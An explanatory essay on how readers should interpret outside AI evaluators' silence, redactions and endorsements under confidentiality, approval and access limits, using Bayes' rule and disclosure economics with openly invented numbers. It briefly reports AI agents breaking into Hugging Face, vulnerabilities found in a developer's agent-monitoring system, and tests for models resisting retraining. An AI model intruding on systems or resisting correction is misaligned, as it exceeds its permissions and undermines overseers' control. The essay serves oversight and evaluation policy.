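# What an AI evaluator's silence or endorsement tells the public when its freedom to speak is limited

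## How a reader can learn from a statement or from its absence

Companies that build advanced AI systems increasingly let outside organisations test those systems. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that a system would work against the people running it. The tester usually signs an agreement, gets some form of access for a few days or months, and may then publish an account of its findings.

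Three parties have an interest in that account. The developer is the company that builds the AI system and grants access to it, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. The evaluator is the outside organisation that tests the system or reviews the developer's safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, is the best documented example. The public is everyone else who has to decide what to believe, including customers, legislators and journalists.

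Most of this testing is voluntary. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, but California's new scheme for designating verification organisations does not oblige developers to use one, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Within weeks the companies and evaluators were negotiating over who decides what the evaluators may publish, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

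### From a finding to the public

The public hears of a danger from an evaluator only if the developer shows the evaluator enough to detect it, the evaluator finds it, the agreement between them allows the evaluator to speak, and the evaluator is willing to.

The developer largely controls what the evaluator sees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers), grey-box access (a partial view of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (a full view, plus the ability to train the model further). Evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude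 Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators embedded with a developer see more, but the developer still controls what they see. Under the November arrangement, OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold material for reasons of security, feasibility or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Finding a danger takes skill and time, and evaluators are short of both. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators could not query the model involved, and that there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which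 were often unreliable. An investigation like that can miss a danger, and so leave it unreported, even when everyone acts in good faith and the evaluator is free to publish everything it finds.

### Four limits on what evaluators say

Four things can stop an evaluator from telling the public what it noticed: confidentiality agreements, approval rights, non-disparagement terms and dependence on the developer for access. The first three are legal limits that the evaluator accepts in a contract, and the developer can sue over a breach. Access dependence needs no contract, because the evaluator may stay quiet to keep its access.

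A confidentiality agreement is a promise to keep certain information secret, and the strictest kind covers the findings themselves. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under those terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. A milder agreement protects only trade secrets, but it can be hard to decide what counts as one. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

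An approval right lets the developer read a draft and then block or change it before publication, so its decision can depend on whether the news is bad. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a scheme in which evaluators on the lowest tier of access need Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR faces only narrow redactions that it may question in public. OpenAI denied to Reuters that it was seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

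A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticise a company, even on the basis of public information. An evaluator bound only by confidentiality could still read a developer's published safety report and call it weak. Under a non-disparagement term, it could praise the report but not criticise it. Evaluators also adopt restraints of their own that can look similar from outside. METR tells its staff to base any comment about a developer on public information and to avoid sweeping statements about a company's abilities, whether favourable or hostile. METR set this rule itself to prevent leaks and can change it at any time.

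An evaluator has access dependence when it needs the developer's consent to do its next evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* describes an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings or disclosures that could cost them future access. This pressure can exist even when the developer pays no fees. METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, but it relies on them for access to models and uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of a model. Researchers outside any partnership are also exposed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently? (2026)* notes that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. This argument rests on incentives, and it would be hard to count how many reports were softened, because whatever evaluators held back would never have been written down.

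An outside reader needs to know whether each of these limits stops bad news more often than good news. A blanket confidentiality agreement stops both, while a non-disparagement term stops only criticism. Dependence on the developer for access also discourages criticism. A developer's right to approve publication may or may not favor good news, depending on how the developer uses it.

### Kinds of silence

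"The evaluator has said nothing" can describe several quite different situations.

An evaluator may be silent because no evaluation took place. In that case there is no result to suppress, but the developer's decision not to arrange a test may be a clue. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers who commission reviews case by case may be more willing to do so when they expect favourable findings.

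An evaluator may have tested a system without telling the public. An outsider cannot distinguish this from a system that no one tested, and evaluators try to keep it that way. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and restricts details about it to the researchers directly involved. In its rules, METR also warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, because if it truthfully denied access whenever it had none, a refusal to comment would reveal that it had access.

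A third possibility is that the public knows about the evaluation but has seen no report. Sometimes the work is unfinished. In November 2026, Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which described a six-week assessment and what the lab expected to publish from it. Readers of the announcement will be able to notice if nothing comes out. In other cases the developer may have used an exit clause, which would let it block the findings but still make the purpose and dates of the engagement public. Charnock and colleagues discuss such a clause as a way to make participation easier, but they also worry that a bare notice that a review occurred could give false comfort if people take participation as a sign of good practice.

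Finally, a report may be published with parts missing. METR and Redwood Research also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported. By contrast, when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's testing methods for its gpt-oss models, it told readers that it had removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request and that its conclusions had not changed. Readers can take a gap into account if the evaluator tells them that something is missing and how much it matters. For this reason, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls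 it essential that OpenAI agreed to give Apollo "meta-transparency" rights, which let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

### Kinds of endorsement

Endorsements vary just as much, and people tend to confuse them. A favourable conclusion is the evaluator's own judgement, after its own investigation, that some risk is low. Agreement with the developer's report is narrower, because the developer assembles the evidence and makes the argument, and the evaluator checks whether the argument is sound.

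The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, makes much the same distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It uses "robustness" for assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods and "confirmation" for those in which they check the developer's. Confirmation is valuable because a reviewer may catch a badly designed test or a conclusion that goes further than the data support. But the Forum acknowledges that a reviewer who only reads documents learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, not whether they work under attack.

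A mention in the developer's own documents is hardly an endorsement by the evaluator, because the developer wrote it. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI added that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. A reader learns from such a list only that outside groups examined the model.

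The public may learn little from seeing an evaluator named in a system card. The GPT-4 system card named the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, as an early tester, but also disclosed that the Center could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and had no access to the final version. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude.

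### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule turns all this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 10% probability of danger means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio above 1 should make the reader more worried, and a ratio below 1 less. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation should not change how worried the reader is, however reassuring it sounds.

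The following example uses invented numbers, which stay the same each time it appears. Before any evaluation, a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the evaluator has a 60% chance of finding the danger, which reflects both what the developer shows the evaluator and how well the evaluator searches. The evaluator never raises a false alarm.

Suppose for now that the evaluator would always report what it finds, and the public hears of no concern. With a dangerous system that happens 40% of the time, because the evaluator misses the danger. With a safe system it happens every time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.4, and

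new odds = 1/9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.044

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.0444 give 0.0444 ÷ 1.0444, or about 4.3%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are dangerous, and the evaluator catches 60 of them. It reports no concern about the other 40 or about the 900 safe ones. Of these 940 systems, 40 are dangerous, or about 4.3%.

The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among common reasoning flaws. The example suggests that this warning is only partly right. An evaluator's silence is evidence of absence if the evaluator searched properly and would have spoken up about a problem. Here, silence cuts the risk by more than half, but it would be a mistake to treat the remaining 4.3% as zero.

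This example depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the invented evaluator never raises a false alarm, so a single reported concern would make danger certain. No real evaluator is that reliable. The second assumption, that the evaluator would always report a danger it found, matters more. If one of the four limits can keep a discovered danger from the public, silence becomes more probable when the system is dangerous, and the likelihood ratio rises from 0.4 towards 1. The reader should then take less comfort from silence.

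### Statements that others can check

So far the example has covered only whether the evaluator makes a report. In practice, it also matters a great deal whether anyone can check the report's claims.

A verifiable disclosure is a statement that its maker can withhold but cannot fake, because others can check it. A benchmark score for a publicly available model comes close, since sceptics can rerun the test. Evaluators can sometimes do such work without asking the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks the evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 "No company involvement", while most of the others it lists are partnerships.

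Statements at the other end have no consequences for the speaker, and economists call them cheap talk. After the review of its monitoring system, OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators reported this and added that they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI may well have patched everything, but a company that had patched only half of the vulnerabilities could have made the same statement, and a reader can't tell the difference until somebody tests the patches. The claim does carry some risk, because a falsehood might come out later and embarrass the company, but that risk is only as strong a deterrent as the chance of discovery. If safe and dangerous developers are equally likely to make a statement, its likelihood ratio is 1.

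The public can usually only partly check an evaluator's statement that "we found no serious problem." It can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, so it has to rely on the evaluator's reputation and whatever evidence is published. Charnock and colleagues argue that the main advantage of detailed reports over summaries is that readers can examine the reasoning and tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones.

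The same distinction applies to missing statements. A reader learns little when a developer doesn't offer a reassurance that any company could give. It is much odder for a developer to withhold good news that it could easily prove, so a reader can infer more from that silence. Even a statement without proof can be set up so that its disappearance informs readers. A warrant canary, for example, is a regularly repeated notice that no gag order has arrived. In each case, what a reader can infer from silence depends on what the silent party could have said and who would have believed it.

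## The theory that silence reveals the worst

A company that can prove its product is good has an obvious reason to do so. Between 1978 and 1981, a handful of economists argued that once the sellers of the best products show their proof, the sellers of the next best have to follow, and so on down, until buyers can assume that anyone still keeping quiet has the worst product on the market. Economists call this unraveling, and *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces it to four papers.

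The earliest paper is Viscusi's *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (1978). Lemons are bad used cars. If buyers can't tell them from good ones, every car sells for an average price, so owners of above-average cars get less than their cars are worth. Viscusi looked at certification as an alternative to leaving such a market, and described a process that "unravels from the top down". Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, dealt with bids to buy companies. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended their result to a seller who has no competitors and will never meet the customer again, because that seller has the strongest incentive to mislead. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, recast the argument as a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which facts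 to show a decision-maker.

### Five grades

Suppose an outside tester gives every AI system a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the five grades are equally common. Each developer learns its system's grade and can publish it or say nothing, but it can't lie. Customers pay according to the grade they expect. The numbers here and in the worked examples below are invented.

If no developer publishes, customers learn nothing from silence, so they expect the average grade, which is 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 lose money by staying quiet, so they publish. Customers can work out that silence now means a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 publish too. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so developers with a 2 publish as well. Only developers with a 1 remain, and they get the same price whether they publish or not.

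| Grades still silent | What silence is worth | Who gains by publishing | Likelihood ratio of silence for "this system is a 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody | no upper limit |

The last column divides the probability of silence from a developer with a 1 by the probability of silence from a developer with any better grade. In the second row, for example, a developer with a 1 is certain to be silent, while developers with two of the four better grades are silent, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. In the last row, silence proves that the grade is a 1.

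This doesn't have to happen in stages in a real market, because a manager holding a 2 can work through the steps in her head and publish on the first day.

Milgrom's proof doesn't need these steps. A developer can always publish its exact grade, so in any stable outcome no developer receives less than its grade is worth. Customers who reason correctly don't overpay on average, so if no developer receives too little, none can receive too much. Each therefore receives exactly what its grade is worth, and bad developers can't pass for better ones.

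The same reasoning applies to statements that are true but vague. Grossman imagines a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller announces that it contains at least six, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Similarly, if a developer writes in a safety document only that outside experts examined its model, a sceptical reader can assume the shortest and shallowest examination that fits those words.

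### What has to be true

The argument depends on five conditions:

- The holder of the information can't lie about it, because others can check.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Readers know that the holder has the information.
- Everyone agrees which results are good.
- Readers are sceptical, and treat a missing result as a deliberate choice.

Milgrom acknowledges that his version rests on an extreme assumption about what buyers can check. They must be able to verify what the seller tells them about the product and, in effect, the claim "I have reported everything I know."

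The argument doesn't require competition or a track record. Grossman's buyers have never dealt with the seller and only ask who would profit from keeping quiet. That makes the argument attractive for AI, where there are few leading developers and each new system has no track record.

### A developer holding a report

The theory best fits the developer. Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* describes sellers who obtain verifiable information from a certifier and then disclose it to the market. A developer that commissions an outside evaluation is in much the same position. Suppose it has announced the evaluation and put the model on sale, but no report has appeared. A favourable report would have reassured customers and legislators, so if the developer was free to publish the report and didn't, readers have reason to suspect it was unfavourable.

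The strength of that reason depends on the five conditions. A developer can't easily fake a report that an evaluator publishes under its own name. It can more easily slant its own summary of the report. The main protection then is that the evaluator might object in public, as METR did when it wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4. An evaluator under a strict confidentiality agreement might be unable to object, so such an agreement makes the developer's good news less believable.

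Publishing usually has a cost, since a detailed report can expose trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a safeguard. Grossman concedes that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Suppose that, in the five-grade example, publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 1.2 grades. Publishing a 5 is then worth 3.8 and publishing a 4 is worth 2.8. The 5s publish, which lowers the value of silence to 2.5, so the 4s publish too. Silence is now worth 2. Publishing a 3 would be worth only 1.8, so developers with a 3 stay quiet along with the 1s and 2s, and the unraveling stops. Silence is still bad news, but its likelihood ratio for a grade of 1 is only 2, so the reader's estimate of the probability that the system is a 1 should rise only from 20% to 33%.

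Readers should therefore consider exactly what the developer withheld. Security is a fair reason to withhold 61 pages on the weaknesses of a monitoring system, as OpenAI did after the METR and Redwood review. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a one-line conclusion, which takes almost no effort to publish and would not help attackers.

Readers often don't know whether the developer has a report. Evaluators keep unreleased models secret, and a silent exit would let a developer leave an evaluation without the public learning that it took part. Even when readers know a test took place, silence may not reveal a bad result. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller with a bad result keeps quiet and passes for one whose test was inconclusive. A developer can also avoid having a bad result to disclose by not testing. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work by Matthews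 and Postlewaite in which sellers choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. Public announcements, such as OpenAI's naming of its first four assessors, help because readers then know to expect results.

A developer that leaves results out of a short document gives weaker evidence that they are bad than one that refuses to publish anything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the facts that the seller holds. The seller reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported. If a developer has ten test results but room for only three, and reports a 5 and two 4s, a sceptical reader can conclude that the other seven are 4s or lower, but not that they are all 1s.

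A reader also has to know what to ask. Grossman notes in a footnote that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may not know which to ask about. The same problem arises with AI systems, probably to a greater degree. A developer's silence about whether its model can resist retraining is informative only if readers had grounds to think that somebody had tested for it.

Finally, readers may not be sceptical enough, as Jin and colleagues found in the laboratory. This changes what even a sceptical reader should infer from silence. If most customers treat silence as an average result and pay what they would for a 3, developers with a 2 have no reason to publish, and those with a 3 gain nothing by publishing. A careful reader should then value silence at somewhere between 1.5 and 2 rather than assume the worst, because developers with mediocre results may be silent too.

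### Good results that stay private

In the cases discussed so far, developers stayed silent because they had something unflattering to hide or found publication too expensive. Sometimes a developer with good news keeps it private even when publishing is free.

In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2005) ask why Los Angeles had to force restaurants to display their hygiene grades when a high proportion had an A. They answer that diners already have some idea of which restaurants are good. A well-regarded restaurant does fine without displaying its grade, and the restaurants with the most to gain from displaying an A are the ones that barely earned it, so displaying one can make a restaurant look worried.

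Their model uses university instructors. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and in one version everyone above 1/3 has a doctorate. Students form their own impression, which is favourable with a probability equal to the instructor's quality. If nobody mentions their doctorate, students with a favourable impression estimate the instructor's quality at 2/3, and the others estimate it at 1/3. An instructor who only just qualified can expect an average rating of

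1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9

while the best instructor can expect 2/3. The barely qualified instructor has the most to gain by speaking up, so students who hear someone boast can reasonably suspect that he is the barely qualified one, and rate him at 1/3. That is worse than 4/9, so even he keeps quiet.

The same model has another stable outcome, in which everyone with a doctorate mentions it. The first outcome also depends on the achievement being common. If the doctorate required a quality above about 0.52, everyone who had one would disclose it. Harbaugh and To checked the idea against voicemail greetings and course syllabi in 26 Californian economics departments. Professors were significantly less likely to use a title in departments with doctoral programmes, where a doctorate is less remarkable. The pattern fits the theory, though local custom could also explain it.

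For AI, this explanation fits minor credentials best. If nearly any developer can truthfully claim that an outside group tried its model, a respected developer may not bother to mention it, and readers shouldn't hold the omission against it. The explanation fits detailed results much less well. Harbaugh and To show that if the grading is fine enough, full disclosure becomes the only stable outcome again. A developer that withholds a long report with specific findings can't plausibly give modesty as the reason. The explanation also assumes that the audience has some knowledge of its own, but most people know little about whether a new AI system would help with a biological attack, and they won't find out by using it for everyday work.

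A developer may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, University of Washington economists Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe their model of a firm that sells securities and knows how variable its cash flows are. Some investors like variability and others dislike it, and the firm can't tell which kind it faces. Firms with very high or very low variability stay silent, while those in the middle disclose.

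A report on a model's hacking skill could put a developer in a similar position, because security companies might pay more for a skilled model while a regulator might want to restrict it. Suppose skill is 1, 3 or 5 with equal probability, a security company values the model at its skill level, and the regulator's goodwill is worth 6 minus that level. The developer is equally likely to face either audience. If its model's skill is 1 or 5, publishing gets it either 1 or 5, depending on the audience. If developers at both of those levels stay silent, either audience expects the average skill, 3, and the developer gets 3. Publishing also yields 3 on average, but a developer that dislikes risk will prefer the certain 3. A developer whose model's skill is 3 gets 3 whether or not it publishes.

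Bond and Zeng's argument depends on firms disliking risk. They explain that uncertainty about the audience isn't enough, because firms could still be ranked by their average payoff from disclosure, and the unraveling would start again from the top. As support, they cite a study of business schools in which, by their account, top schools are least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools most likely. Jin and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that lower-ranked programmes display their rankings less. Both could be right if mid-ranked schools advertise most, but ordinary unraveling would also leave the lower-ranked schools silent.

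In the hacking example, silence doubles the odds that the model is a 5, from 1:2 to 1:1, so a worried reader should become more worried. But silence is just as likely to come from a developer whose model is bad at hacking and who doesn't want the security companies to find out.

### Why an evaluator's silence is different

Unraveling starts with someone who profits from good news and can publish it at will, which describes many developers but fits evaluators poorly.

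An evaluator may prefer to publish bad news, because a nonprofit that exists to look for dangers could gain more standing from finding one than from reporting that a system is safe. If it were completely free to publish, the five-grade argument would apply in reverse. The evaluator would publish the 1s and 2s first, readers would raise their estimate of the systems it hadn't mentioned, and it would then have a reason to publish the 3s and later the 4s. In the end its silence would suggest a 5, the best grade, whereas a developer's silence could suggest the worst.

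Real evaluators also want the developer to invite them back, and publishing jeopardizes that mainly when the findings are bad. Outsiders can't see how a particular evaluator weighs that risk against the wish to warn the public. Readers also can't assume that an evaluator has a firm result to hide, since it may have had too little access to reach one. Of the theory's conditions, evaluators come closest to meeting truthfulness, though outsiders can rarely check.

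Control over publication matters even more. Suppose an evaluator wants to publish every grade, but the developer has an approval right and blocks the 1s and 2s. Silence then implies an average grade of 1.5. An evaluator that gave a 2 would like to tell readers that it wasn't a 1, but only the developer can make that public, by approving the report. The developer has a reason to approve it only if readers know that an evaluation took place and that the developer could have released the result. Readers who know this can treat the silence as the developer's choice and judge it as they would any seller's decision to withhold a result.

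Under a blanket confidentiality agreement, the evaluator is silent about all five grades, so its silence is worth 3 and has a likelihood ratio of 1. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was close to this case. OpenAI and Anthropic could have released METR's findings themselves, so readers could learn more from what those two companies chose to publish than from METR's silence.

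## What silence means when the evaluator may be unable to speak

If anyone with good news is free to prove it, readers can assume the worst from silence. Under a blanket confidentiality agreement like the one that covered METR's early work, they can learn nothing from it. Most real silences fall between these cases. In the 1980s, accounting researchers worked out much of what readers can infer when publishing has a cost or when the silent party may have nothing it can publish. The numbers in the worked examples below are again invented.

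### When publishing is costly

Verrecchia (1983) imagined a manager who knows what a firm is worth and can prove it to investors, but only at a fixed cost. The cost might be the expense of verifying the information, or the advantage it gives to rivals. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the condition for a manager who is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. If that manager's firm is worth T and disclosure costs c, then

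T − c = the average worth of all firms below T

The left side is what the manager keeps after disclosing, and the right side is what investors will pay for a silent firm. Suppose the quality of AI systems runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The average below T is then T/2, so T = 2c. If publishing costs 0.1, developers whose systems have a quality below 0.2 stay silent, and customers value those systems at 0.1. If it costs 0.5 or more, no developer gains by publishing, because even the best would keep at most 0.5, which is what customers pay for an average system.

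More precise information also lowers the cut-off, because withholding it hurts the firm more, according to a later paper by Verrecchia that Richarson (2001) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*. So if the cost of publishing is the same, silence after a six-week investigation inside a company should worry a reader more than silence after a few days of querying a model.

Smith also concludes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Investors who reason correctly pay the right price on average either way, so the cost of disclosure is a pure loss to the firm. A developer that signs a blanket confidentiality agreement before testing starts may have the same motive. The signature isn't a sign of a bad result unless the developer already had a good idea, from its own tests, of what the evaluator would find.

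### When there may be nothing to publish

Costs can't explain every silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price but wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed the same problem and concluded that managers disclose only part of what they know, because investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or has bad news. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, point out that a manager who knows nothing can't credibly say so, which lets a manager with bad news appear uninformed too.

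Smith notes that the same arithmetic covers a manager who has the information but can't credibly convey it, so the model is useful for AI evaluations. A developer may have no result because the testing was inconclusive, or it may have a report that it can't release because of a contract or a security rule. Let p be the probability that a developer can publish a result, and assume p is the same whether the result is good or bad.

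Suppose quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1, and customers expect developers who can publish to do so if their quality is above some cut-off x*. Silence then comes from two groups. Developers who can't publish are a share 1 − p of the total, and their average quality is 1/2. Developers who could publish but fall below the cut-off are a share p × x*, with an average quality of x*/2. Customers therefore value a silent system at

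[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p x* × x*/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p x*]

A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so this value must equal x*. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

p x*² + 2(1 − p) x* − (1 − p) = 0

Write s for the square root of 1 − p. The positive solution is

x* = (s − s²) ÷ (1 − s²) = s ÷ (1 + s)

| Probability of being able to publish (p) | Cut-off, which is also the value of silence (x*) | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who could have published | Chance that a silent system is in the worst tenth |
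|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 91% |

When only half of developers can publish, those in the bottom 41% stay silent even if they are able to publish. They lose little by staying silent, because customers value a silent developer's system at 0.41, compared with 0.5 for an average system. When 90% can publish, only about the bottom quarter choose to stay silent.

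At p = 0.99, silence is nearly as bad a sign as it is under full unraveling. But a small amount of genuine inability can allow much more hiding. Out of 100 developers, one really can't publish, and nine who could stay silent because they can pass for the one who can't.

The model also limits how suspicious a reader should be. Smith cites a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) that no pattern of disclosure could give silence a lower value than it has in this equilibrium. If half of developers can't publish, a customer who values a silent system below 0.41 is too suspicious, however the other half decides what to publish.

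Penalties for hiding information change the cut-off. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In the example above with p = 0.5, a penalty of 0.1 for withholding a result lowers the cut-off from 0.41 to 0.32. Fewer developers then hide their results, and a larger share of the silent ones have a genuine excuse.

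All of this assumes that the silent party wants to look good. If an evaluator mainly wants to warn people, the model is reversed and its silence is good news, though only mildly so if it is often unable to speak. With evenly spread quality, its silence implies an expected quality of 1 ÷ (1 + s), where s is the square root of the probability that it can't speak. That is 0.59 if it can speak half the time and 0.91 if it can speak 99% of the time.

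Some parties want to publish both their best and their worst news. *Voluntary Disclosures, Corporate Control, and Investment* (Kumar, Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan, 2012) models managers who care about the share price but also have a long-term stake in the firm. These managers disclose very good news to raise the price and very bad news to stop shareholders from putting too much money into a poor project, but keep middling news private. A developer that feared a disaster with its own system might behave the same way, and its silence would then suggest a mediocre result. Outsiders would find this inference hard to rely on, because they would need to know how much the developer cares about the long term.

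### Two silences that point in opposite directions

In the earlier example, the system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the evaluator finds a danger 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If this evaluator publishes only warnings and is free to publish them, its silence lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 4.3%.

Now suppose the evaluator publishes only one in five of its adverse findings, because of its contract or because it fears losing access. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous. The evaluator finds 60 of these and publishes 12 warnings. The public hears nothing about the other 88 dangerous systems or the 900 safe ones, so a system without a warning has an 88 in 988 chance of being dangerous, or 8.9%, compared with 10% for all systems. The likelihood ratio has risen from 0.4 to 0.88, so silence is now only weak evidence that a system is safe.

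A different kind of silence arises when the public expects a favourable report and doesn't get one. Suppose a developer announces an evaluation and will release the report only if it is favourable. The evaluator writes a favourable report on 90% of safe systems, and its work on the other 10% is inconclusive. It also writes one on the 40% of dangerous systems whose danger it misses. A report is therefore missing for 60% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6:

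new odds = 1/9 × 6 ≈ 0.67

That is a probability of 40%. The reader became less worried when the evaluator gave no warning, but four times as worried as before when it gave no praise.

A missing report is much weaker evidence of danger if reports often disappear for other reasons. Suppose the company's lawyers block half of all reports regardless of their conclusions, and the developer releases only the favourable ones among the rest. The public sees a report on 45% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. No report appears for 55% of safe systems and 80% of dangerous ones, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.45 and the probability of danger to 13.9%.

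### Gags that depend on the finding

A gag, as used here, is anything that keeps a finding from the public, whether a contract term or the fear of losing access. The lawyers in the last example impose a gag that does not depend on the finding. The table shows what happens to both silences as such a gag gets stricter.

| Share of reports blocked, whatever they say | Chance of danger if no warning appears | Chance of danger if an expected favourable report is missing |
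|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 40% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 27% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Both columns move towards 10%, the estimate before any evaluation, but at different speeds. Blocking one report in ten barely changes what a reader can infer from the absence of a warning, but when a favourable report is missing, it lowers the estimate from 40% to 27%. The missing report was alarming because safe systems rarely lacked one, and a few arbitrary blocks leave far more safe systems without one.

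If a gag blocks every warning but no favourable reports, the absence of a warning is uninformative, and the estimate stays at 10%. The estimate is still 40% when a favourable report is missing. Readers who know that a developer can block bad news should therefore worry about a missing favourable report but not be reassured by a lack of warnings.

When an evaluator publishes only warnings, it makes no difference why reports are blocked. Safe systems never produce a warning in this example, so only the share of warnings that get published matters. The reader's estimate is 8.9% whether lawyers block four in five reports regardless of content or a developer deliberately blocks four in five bad findings.

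When classifying a real contract, it helps to ask whether the person who blocks a report already knows its findings. A ban on describing a model's internal design, agreed before testing, is fairly close to the case of the blind lawyers, but a right to refuse consent after reading the draft is not. Reuters saw a contract that can stop evaluation firms from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The wording applies equally to good and bad news, but a company that has read a draft could withhold consent more readily when the news is bad.

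Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow redaction for confidentiality but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Even if both sides keep to those terms, redactions may fall more heavily on unfavourable findings, since a detailed account of a security hole is both unfavourable and sensitive.

That overlap can reverse the inference. Suppose the same evaluator now publishes adverse findings as well as favourable ones. If a confidentiality rule stops a fifth of reports of either kind, a system with no report has a 7.4% chance of being dangerous, and silence is mildly reassuring. If the rule stops a fifth of favourable reports but three-fifths of adverse ones, that chance is 14.9%, and silence is a reason to worry, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

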